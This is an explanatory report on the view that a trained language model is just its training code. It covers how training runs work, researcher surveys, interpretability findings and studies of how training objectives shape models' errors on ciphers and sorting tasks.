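# The view that a trained language model is nothing but its training code, and what that view leaves out

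## How a language model is made, from training code to behaviour

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Engineers write a program to train the model, rather than the rules it uses to answer questions. They run this program over a very large body of text, and it adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions.

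Some people who know this process well think the finished model is little more than its training code and the objective that code optimises. On this view, which this report calls the code-only view, anyone who knows the code and the objective knows what the trained model is. Whether that is true depends on what besides code goes into a training run, and on what comes out.

### What goes into a training run

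In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a 200-line Python program that trains a tiny language model on a list of names and generates new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". It runs in about a minute on a laptop. Commercial models are much larger, but Karpathy says the core procedure is the same and "everything else is just efficiency". In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a larger and equally open model from the company Gensyn. It has 1.61 billion adjustable numbers, and they released it with its data, its code and the means to replay any step of its training.

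Both runs have the same six ingredients.

| Ingredient | What it is | microgpt | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layout of the network: the calculations that turn input text into probabilities | 1 layer, 4,192 weights | 24 layers, 1.61 billion weights |
| Training objective | The quantity that training pushes up or down | Next-token prediction error | Next-token prediction error, plus a small penalty that steadies training |
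| Optimiser | The rule that turns an error into changes to the weights | Adam, 1,000 updates | AdamW, 80,957 updates |
| Data | The text itself | 32,033 names | About 450 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics |
| Data order | Which text comes when | One shuffle of the list | Shuffles within each source, and a random interleaving of the sources |
| Seed | The number that fixes the run's random choices | 42 | 42 |

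Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that make one trained model differ from another with the same architecture. The architecture determines how many weights there are and how they combine, but not their values. Researchers have no way to pick good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, so training starts from random ones.

The data order and seed can determine which texts a model trains on. In Karpathy's program, each update uses a single name and the program stops after 1,000 updates, so it trains on only 1,000 of the 32,033 names. The seed determines which ones because it controls the shuffle. The Open-1B run covered 89% of its collection, so the seed also determined which texts that model never processed.

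### The training loop

Training repeats one short cycle: take some text, measure how badly the model predicts it, and change every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. The measure is the loss. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of log p(actual token | the tokens before it)

The loss is minus the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token probability 1 has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

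The basic update rule is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of L on the current batch

A batch is the portion of text used in one update. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. The update multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and subtracts the result from the weights. This moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

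Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five words and five weights, one score per word, all starting at zero. The text so far is "the cat sat on the", and the next word in the training text is "mat". The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so equal scores give every word a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61.

For this kind of model, the gradient entry for the correct word is its probability minus one, here −0.8, and the entry for each wrong word is its probability, here 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.77 (chosen to give a round result), the score of "mat" rises to 0.62 and the scores of the other four words fall to −0.15. The probability of "mat" is now 0.35 and the loss is 1.05. A second update brings the probability to 0.5 and the loss to 0.69.

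A real network uses the same weights in every context rather than storing a separate score for "mat" in this sentence, so an update that improves one prediction changes many others, some for the worse. Practical optimisers also refine the basic update rule. Adam, which Karpathy's program uses, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and sets a separate step size for each weight from these averages.

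Over 1,000 updates, *microgpt*'s loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. Blind guessing among its 27 tokens (26 letters and an end marker) would give a loss of −log(1/27), or 3.3. The final loss is equivalent to guessing among about eleven tokens. The Open-1B model chooses among 128,256 tokens, and Donaghy and colleagues measured its loss on text they kept out of training. It fell from 6.59 at the first measurement to 2.58, equivalent to guessing among about thirteen.

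### The weights as a function of all the ingredients

Each update starts from the weights that the previous update left behind and applies whichever batch comes next. The finished weights therefore depend on the entire sequence:

final weights = F(architecture, objective, optimiser, data, data order, seed, hardware rounding)

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) formalised this function in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They wanted outside auditors to be able to check a developer's account of a model's training data. Their function takes an ordered dataset, settings that include the choice of model, optimiser, loss function and random seeds, and a noise term for the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying that large training runs follow agreed rules, likewise describes a snapshot of the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result"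 of the settings, the seed and the data sequence.

The word "nearly" is there because computers round. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, so two runs with identical code, data and seed can end with slightly different weights. Engineers have shown that they can remove this noise, which Choi and colleagues had treated as irreducible, by forcing every sum into a fixed order, though this makes training somewhat slower. Donaghy and colleagues did so across several makes of chip, and an auditor with a single consumer machine can now recompute any one step of the Open-1B run and compare the result bit for bit. At a much larger scale, the training system of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic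 from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

Training is an ordinary computation, and someone with all the inputs can repeat it exactly. The training code specifies the architecture, objective and optimiser, but the computation also needs data, an order in which to process it, and a random seed before it can produce any weights.

Karpathy's file contains the seed but not the names, only the web address from which the program downloads them. The seed and the list of names together determine the order in which the names are used. Karpathy points out that a user can swap in city names or short poems and get a model that generates those instead, without changing the rest of the code. A defender of the code-only view could reply that the code, broadly understood, includes the data and the seed. The view is then nearly true by definition, but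 the "code" of Open-1B includes some 450 billion tokens of text, too much for a person to read.

Developers who publish everything also keep the parts separate. The release of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of open models, groups models, code and datasets separately. The models come as series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments in training. Engineers save them so that they can resume after a crash (the Open-1B run restarted six times), and researchers use them to see how a model changed during training.

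### From base model to assistant

A model trained only to predict text is a base model. A person uses it by supplying a prompt, which is text for the model to continue. The weights stay fixed during this process. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "mat" from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing any weight.

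A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer or four more questions, as on an exam sheet, because both are plausible continuations. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant in several stages. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but replaces the general text with curated conversations. Many developers then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates itself. A person, another model or a checking program scores each answer. The objective is to increase this score, called the reward, so the updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

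*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline in full, from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included very long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine more days.

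At the smaller size, 7 billion weights, the team made three models from one base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers briefly and directly. The third, RL-Zero, was made by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model, without the curated conversations. All three share the same architecture and the same first several trillion tokens of training. Their later training differed, so their weights and behaviour differ too. Behaviour here means a regularity in a model's outputs across many inputs, such as brevity. A score on a mathematics test is a single number that records how often the outputs were correct, so it is not a behaviour in this sense.

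The order of the training stages also varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained descendants, gives the order for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, the three whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and had a further alignment stage at the end. A model's training history consists of the particular data, their order, the random choices and the order of the stages.

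### Three meanings of "the model"

In everyday use, "the model" can mean a program, a set of weights or an assistant, and a statement true of one may be false of another.

The program is the code that defines the network and trains it. It can be very short, as in *microgpt*. Willison (2025) reported that Karpathy's earlier *nanochat* covers training, text generation and a chat page in about 8,000 lines, and can produce a simple conversational model for about $100.

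A training run produces the weights, which are what a company distributes when it releases an "open-weight" model. Anyone can download and run the weights of Qwen or DeepSeek, but the developers disclose only part of their data and training methods, so a user can have the trained model without knowing fully how it was made. Someone with the code for *microgpt*, by contrast, has no trained model until the program has run. Having the weights also does not mean understanding them. As Trott writes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, engineers set the data, the objective and the architecture but typically do not control which internal mechanisms develop. Researchers cannot read the weights as they read the code.

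The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, defines the assistant as "the entity that the end user or developer interacts with". A language model can continue any text, but OpenAI has fine-tuned its models on conversations in which they write only one participant's lines, so the Spec treats "model" and "assistant" as roughly synonymous. This shorthand is reasonable in a document about conduct, but it leaves out some of what shapes that conduct. OpenAI and outside developers can insert messages that the user never sees, and these can change how the assistant acts without changing any of the model's weights.

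The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. On his account, the assistant is distinct from the weights, and one set of weights supports many such entities at once. Other writers describe the assistant as a character, or persona, that post-training selects from the many a base model can produce.

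## Who regards a model as nothing but its code, and why

Someone who calls a language model "just code" may mean any of three things. The identity claim is that the model is its training code. On this view, the program and the objective determine everything about the model, and a training run only works out the consequences. The explanation claim is that the training code offers the best available understanding of the model. The deflation claim is that the model must be simple because its code is short and simple, however impressive its answers look.

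A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the rest, though it is easy to slide from one to another. The identity claim, read literally, is false, because *microgpt*'s code produces a different model when it is trained on different data. The explanation and deflation claims need a closer look, because both depend on what it takes to understand a system.

### The code as the best available explanation

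The most careful defence of the explanation claim is Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Lillicrap is an AI researcher and Kording a neuroscientist. They wrote mainly for neuroscientists, three years before ChatGPT, and their main examples are networks that recognise objects in photographs or play the board game Go.

Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students who are taught such code gain a meaningful understanding of how these systems work. Training sets the network's millions of weights, and researchers can read every weight and recompute every step, so in one sense they have a complete description. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

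They attribute the difference to compactness, arguing that so far people have meaningfully understood only things that have a short description. A short description is also easier to adapt. An engineer who knows the architecture, the objective and the learning rule can vary them to build a system for a different problem. Someone who has only the finished weights of an image classifier, and no idea how it learned, can do little with it except classify images.

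Two board games show why some skills have short descriptions and others seem not to. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for perfect Go, despite centuries of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are 10^1600 reasonably probable Go games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options at each. A rule that eliminated half of these games would still leave 5 × 10^1599. The rules for playing Go well have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that the rules left out of any short list of the most useful ones still matter a great deal. A network that handles many tasks at a human level should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

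Attempts to shrink trained networks supported the same conclusion. In 2019, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not understand the compressed versions either.

Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example of detail that is hard to compress. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song features red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a system has to learn them from experience. Lillicrap and Kording therefore concede that most of the information in a working model comes from the world rather than the training code.

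That concession counts against the identity and deflation claims. A model is not its training code if most of what specifies it comes from its data, and short code can produce a complex model if trained networks resist compression. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the code because the trained network is so complicated.

Their case for the explanation claim also has a gap. They describe our understanding of trained networks as "massively more shallow" than our understanding of the code. This compares how well people understand two different things, so it does not follow that understanding the code amounts to understanding the trained network, and they do not say that it does. The best explanation also depends on the question. The code helps an engineer who wants to build another such network, but it does little to help a user who wants to know why this network classified a particular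 dog as a cat.

The leverage argument has also become weaker, because engineers now routinely build variants from finished weights. The Olmo 3 team made three quite different models from one base model, and people who download open weights can fine-tune them for new purposes without repeating the original training. A defender could rightly answer that fine-tuning still requires understanding how networks learn, but engineers then get leverage from the weights as well as the code.

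Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may one day find an intermediate language that explains trained networks better. As a test, they propose that this language should let a programmer write a strong Go-playing network directly, without training. They are sceptical of a popular analogy with physics. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting their behaviour. Each cell in a brain may be unique and still be affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. A rough summary might still predict something limited, such as eye movements, but they expect no compact summary to reproduce a skill that depends on so much learned detail.

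### Simple code and simple models

The view that a model is nothing but its code has an older source in the experience of reading a program and finding nothing mysterious in it. Joseph Weizenbaum described this experience in *ELIZA* (1966), where he presented his early chatbot. It imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. He wrote that once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", it looks like "a mere collection of procedures", and the observer thinks, "I could have written that".

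Karpathy's short programs give many readers their first look inside a language model, and can lead them to think that the model is nothing but its code. Karpathy calls *microgpt* the product of a decade-long effort to reduce language models to their essentials. It comes with a series of simpler versions, which start with a table that counts which letter follows which and add one idea at a time until they reach the full program. Karpathy answers the question of whether the model understands anything by saying that "no magic is happening" and that the mechanism is "fully contained in the 200 lines above", but he lets readers decide whether this counts as understanding.

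The same post also shows where the deflation claim goes wrong. Karpathy calls the weights "the knowledge of the model" and says that they capture regularities in the names: many names start with a consonant, "q" and "u" tend to appear together, and three consonants in a row are rare. The model learned these regularities, and they are stored in its weights rather than in the program's 200 lines, which contain the procedures for learning and for generating names.

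Like *microgpt*, ELIZA was about 200 lines long, but a person had written the rules it used to answer, so a reader could trace a reply back to a rule. Someone who reads all of *microgpt* knows how the model will learn but still can't tell which names it will produce. Weizenbaum's remark applies to the training program, and applying it to the trained model requires a further argument.

Information theory allows an exact statement of that argument. The complexity of an object, in the sense that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave the word, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Training code outputs the weights only when it also has the data and the seed. For a run without hardware noise, then,

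complexity of the weights ≤ length of the code + length of the data + length of the seed + a constant

Short training code guarantees that the weights have low complexity only if the training data are also short. Open-1B was trained on about 450 billion tokens.

A model can have a short description and still be hard to understand. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, so its code and random seed were nearly enough to reproduce it. A very strong Go player therefore has a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, which complicates Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with tic-tac-toe. But nobody can work out AlphaGo Zero's next move from that description without an enormous computation.

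Explaining how a program works does not always dispel the impression it makes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, people confided personal problems to ELIZA, and their sense of intimacy persisted after Weizenbaum told them how it worked. The reaction of his secretary, who had watched him build the program, troubled him most. Learning how a program works leads some people to see less in it and does not change how others see it, so neither reaction reliably shows what the program can do.

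### What engineers see at work

Ordinary training work keeps engineers' attention on the code. They write it, debug it and share it with colleagues, and they describe it in papers because the description is short enough to fit. As Lillicrap and Kording observe, the papers on AlexNet, an influential image classifier, and on AlphaGo point to their data sources and then describe the architecture, loss function, learning rule and optimisation method. These last four can be written as short equations and recipes. But a reader could look through every image in the training set and still not understand the set as a whole.

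While a model trains, the engineer mostly watches the loss. *microgpt* prints the step number and the loss at each update. In Karpathy's sample run, the loss is 3.37 at the first step, 3.42 at the second and 3.18 at the third, then drifts down with many reversals. These numbers show whether training is working. A person has to wait until the end, generate some names and read them to find out what kind the model invents. Researchers also check for gradients that shrink to nothing or grow too large, and plot how active the network's units are. According to Lillicrap and Kording, these checks serve almost entirely to diagnose faults in training and reveal little about what the network computes.

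Karpathy notes that a wrong setting in a large run can waste millions of dollars of computing, so teams first test settings in many smaller runs. An engineer who spends months on this work has good reason to think that the code and its settings decide the outcome. They do have a large effect on the loss, which is the outcome the engineer measures.

Work on data gets less credit than work on models. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in 2020. They lived in, or worked mainly on projects in, India (23), the United States (16), and countries in East and West Africa (14). All worked on systems whose mistakes could hurt people, in fields such as cancer diagnosis, farming and road safety.

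The researchers, who worked at Google, were studying data cascades, their term for problems with data that set off a chain of worsening effects later in a project. They coded each transcript and found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more. In one example, developers had trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when small specks of dust appeared on the images. Some cascades went unnoticed for two or three years.

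The interviews also showed that work on models led to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and brought little recognition. The remark in the paper's title comes from a practitioner working on health care in India. University courses relied on small, clean datasets and rarely taught students how to collect or repair data, although 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch. When a system performed poorly, some practitioners adjusted the model's settings and left the data alone.

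This evidence concerns what practitioners focus on and are rewarded for, and it bears only indirectly on what they believe. Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners were well aware that data quality mattered. The study is also limited because the researchers recruited through developer communities and personal contacts, relied on self-reports, and interviewed only five people whose main technology was language processing. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT, so they show how a training culture can lead practitioners to neglect data, but not that today's language model developers do.

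### How common the view is

No known survey has asked engineers whether a model is nothing but its code. The most direct evidence is an anecdote from Trott, a cognitive scientist who submitted a paper on how language models adjust a word's meaning to its context. One reviewer made an especially strong form of the explanation claim, objecting that researchers already know, more or less, how these models work, so the mechanism needed no further research. The other reviewers liked the paper, and Trott does not think the objection reflects a widespread opinion.

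Several surveys have asked related questions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022. It asked whether they agreed that a text-only model with enough data and computing power could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The share rose to 67% for models also trained on images or other kinds of input.

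Agreement varied widely by gender and region. 58% of men agreed, compared with 37% of women, as did 61% of respondents in the United States, compared with 31% in Europe. Michael and colleagues based these results on 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans made up 58% of these respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, which probably raised the overall rate of agreement.

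The answers are at best a proxy for opinions about code. The statement concerns a model that could exist, and the researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined. Someone who holds that the training code explains everything about a model could still agree, if they think simple code can produce understanding, while someone who regards trained networks as deeply complex could disagree because they think understanding requires a body or a social life. A few written comments were more relevant. Some respondents objected to any talk of AI systems making decisions, arguing that people can trace every such decision back to human choices about training data, architecture, evaluation and deployment. That view also reduces the model to what its makers did, but it includes the data, which the code-only view leaves out.

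In the same survey, Michael and colleagues asked researchers to predict each other's answers. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. An impression that "most engineers think it's just code", formed from social media or a few conversations, could easily be as far off.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on a topic less directly related to code. In May 2024, 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 adults representative of the US population answered questions about subjective experience, defined as having a first-person point of view on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher put the probability that any AI system then had it at 1%, and the median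 member of the public at 5%. The averages were much higher, 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group gave large probabilities.

The researchers' 1% probably doesn't mean that people who know the code see nothing more in a model. The median researcher gave 25% for 2034, close to the public's 30%, and 70% for 2100, above the public's 60%. The median researcher also gave a 10% chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience, compared with 25% among the public. If researchers thought that a system made by running code could not be more than code, they should have given "never" a high probability. The question about experience is also separate from the question about code, since a model could be too complex for anyone to understand and still feel nothing.

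*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and other fields. Of the 303 who gave complete answers, 29% regarded current systems as intelligent. This figure is also a proxy, because a researcher may decline to call a system intelligent without believing that its training code explains what it does. All three surveys predate the models of 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

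A direct survey would have to separate the three claims. Researchers could ask respondents, for example, whether someone who knew a model's code and objective, but not its data, could predict how it would answer a given set of prompts. Until someone runs such a survey, the evidence supports saying that some people in the field hold a version of the code-only view, but not giving a percentage or calling the view typical.

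### Practitioners who see it differently

Many developers have reasons to look beyond the code because of how the work is organised. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) groups developers by the part of the process they work on. One camp works on architectures and training methods. A second filters and rewrites the data for pre-training (the initial training on general text), and a third handles post-training. The fourth, the engineering camp, makes models larger and uses computing power more efficiently. The fifth controls the finished model through the prompt, without changing the model itself.

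Only the architecture camp treats the data as fixed. Raffel caricatures each camp as convinced that its own work matters most. The pre-training data camp, for example, would accept an ordinary architecture and a standard optimiser as long as it could improve the data. Some developers do talk this way. James Betker, while an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that a model's behaviour comes entirely from its dataset. Raffel's essay is an informal sketch by an experienced researcher and gives no numbers for the camps, but it suggests that the code-only view may be one of several professional biases, each of which mistakes part of the process for the whole. Raffel doubts that development divides this neatly. For instance, whether a way of filtering data is good can depend on what post-training will later try to bring out.

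Josh Batson, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, rejects the code-only view. In a podcast interview, *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), he said that when ordinary software does something unexpected, an engineer can step through the code and find the line responsible. He said that AI models are not like that, because they are closer to biological systems and are better thought of as grown than as engineered.

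In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the published text of an October 2025 talk, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls AI "more akin to something grown than something made" (Clark, 2025). He says developers set up the right initial conditions, and something grows that is too complex for them to have designed. He also describes current systems as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likens training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, and credits the comparison to Chris Olah, another co-founder. A member of the company's interpretability team told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that models are "almost grown".

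These statements show that people close to the work can reject the code-only view, but the statements are not independent of one another, because all come from one company and at least one speaker learned the phrase from a colleague. Clark was also urging the audience to take AI risks seriously, and describing AI as a mysterious creature serves that purpose better than describing it as a pile of arithmetic.

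Trott has used the gardening metaphor and has mixed feelings about it. It quickly conveys how people can create something without fully understanding it, since a gardener chooses the soil, water and light but does not direct the growth itself. However, it leaves out what people fail to understand, and why. Trott notes that developers cannot say in advance which abilities will develop as by-products of learning to predict text, and that they do not know how particular weights produce particular behaviour.

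Trott illustrates both gaps with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers rather than a living thing. Its builders adjust it until it gives off the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it has also learned to drive forwards and backwards at sensible moments. They have some ideas about why this happened, but they cannot say which levers control the driving.

The growth metaphor can also make the code-only view seem more plausible than it is. An acorn carries the instructions for an oak and will not become a birch in different soil. Training code determines much less about the finished model, which changes with the data.

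Batson described to Frazier an experiment that bears on this dispute. Researchers gave a model the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" in the network's activity before the model began the second line. Batson had expected it to compose the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green".

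The finding comes from short prompts and a method that Batson's team regards as imperfect. Still, Batson predicted the wrong strategy despite knowing how such models learn and what their training objective is. The training code is consistent with both the strategy Batson predicted and the one the team found.

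## What the training objective does and does not say about the trained model

Training objectives can help predict how a trained model will behave, even though Batson guessed wrong about one couplet. The best evidence is that researchers have used the next-token objective to predict some of the errors language models make, including errors that look odd in a system able to write a competent essay.

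### Errors that follow from the objective

Biologists often explain an animal by the problems it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored food. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. It argues that a system shaped by autoregression, the task of predicting each word from the words before it, should show traces of that task even when a user asks for something quite different, such as reversing a list.

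Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode a message, you move every letter back by the same number of places. The method is the same for every message and every shift, so a person who can decode one message should be able to decode any other.

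The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), derives the expected errors from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the coded message, which the model has to estimate. The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the message under the cipher. The second is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, regardless of the message. Only one answer fits a given message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are rarely perfect, and if the first factor is small instead of zero for some wrong answers, a common phrase can beat a rare one that fits better.

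In one test the correct answer was "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by one letter, both in code and in English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fit to the coded text is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", and that the sentence with "changed" is 100 times as probable. Multiplying fit by relative probability gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 5 for "changed", so the wrong answer scores higher. If better training lowers the fit for "changed" to 0.001, its score falls to 0.1 and the right answer scores higher. A more capable model should therefore make fewer of these errors, but the remaining ones should still tend to produce common text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's errors should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it does.

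To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made a less probable set by swapping in words that suited the grammar but not the context, and a very improbable set by shuffling the words of those sentences. When they shifted each letter 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

They also expected models to do better on tasks that are common in Internet text than on equally simple tasks that are rare. GPT-4's results in 2023 included these:

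| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 × x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
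| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

In the web text that the researchers counted, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber mentions of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1. Sorting numbers is a check, because mentions of descending order are only about 1.5 times as common as mentions of ascending order, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both orders.

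When GPT-4 could not decode a message at all, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. Given a coded sentence about a university professor, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This also fits the argument, because if every answer seems to match the coded message about equally well, the model will produce the most probable text.

These results are a success for reasoning from the objective, but McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model has to solve by its training text and architecture as well as its training task. A shift of 13 is easier than a shift of 12 because people in online forums use 13 to hide puzzle answers, not because of anything in next-token prediction. If those forums had settled on 12, the same training code should have produced the opposite pattern. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most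 common in the web text. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of documents.

The objective also did not determine how the models decoded. The journal study covered five models, and most did markedly better at a shift of 13 than at other shifts. Claude 3 did too, but it also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general procedure than the others. The predictions also concern only which of two tasks is harder for a model, not whether it can do either.

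### Reasoning models and later tests

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of their earlier study on this model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). If the errors in the earlier study came from next-word prediction, training for a different goal might have removed them.

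Training o1 to reason removed many of these weaknesses. When o1 formed words from the second letters of the words in a list, it was right 99.9% of the time. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens to reach improbable answers. It had little trouble with rare versions of a task until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

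McCoy and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training affected the model, and that a full analysis has to consider every objective used on a model. That is reasonable, but it makes the approach less predictive. The approach gave no estimate in advance of how much of the old pattern would survive, and a much larger or smaller effect would also have fit it.

No known study has repeated the output-probability test on the models of 2025 or 2026, but partial retests suggest that the original tasks have become much easier. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on single seven-letter words encoded with all 25 possible shift ciphers. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, decoded 98.4% at its highest effort setting. In 2023 GPT-4 had scored below 3% on 22 of the 25 shifts,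 but that test used whole sentences and did not prompt the model to reason. *Strategy-Induct* used only high-probability words, so its results cannot show whether improbable answers are still harder. They do show that models trained on the same objective can perform very differently. Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models to predict text, and the largest decoded 44.2% of the words while the smallest decoded 0.8%.

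Writing out the steps accounts for much of the improvement. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a message correctly after listing how each letter maps to another, but gave a wrong answer when it encoded a message without any steps. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for counting letters. Across six models, accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set high. The two Claude models in the test made no mistakes either way. GPT-5.4 got one question wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it. A user can therefore correct an error like this by changing one setting, without further training.

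Other recent failures seem related to the 2023 errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that models which solved well-known puzzles tended to fail on versions altered to make them trivial, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Several models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 1,145 questions with similar traps, the best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes such mistakes to a tendency to give the answer that would be right in most similar-sounding situations.

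This explanation resembles the one McCoy and colleagues gave. They tested theirs by comparing accuracy with the measured frequency of a task or the probability of an answer, which none of the three studies does. Wu and colleagues selected questions that made a strong model fail, so their figures do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They found that models could often supply the missing fact when asked about it directly, so the failures did not always come from a lack of knowledge.

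### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

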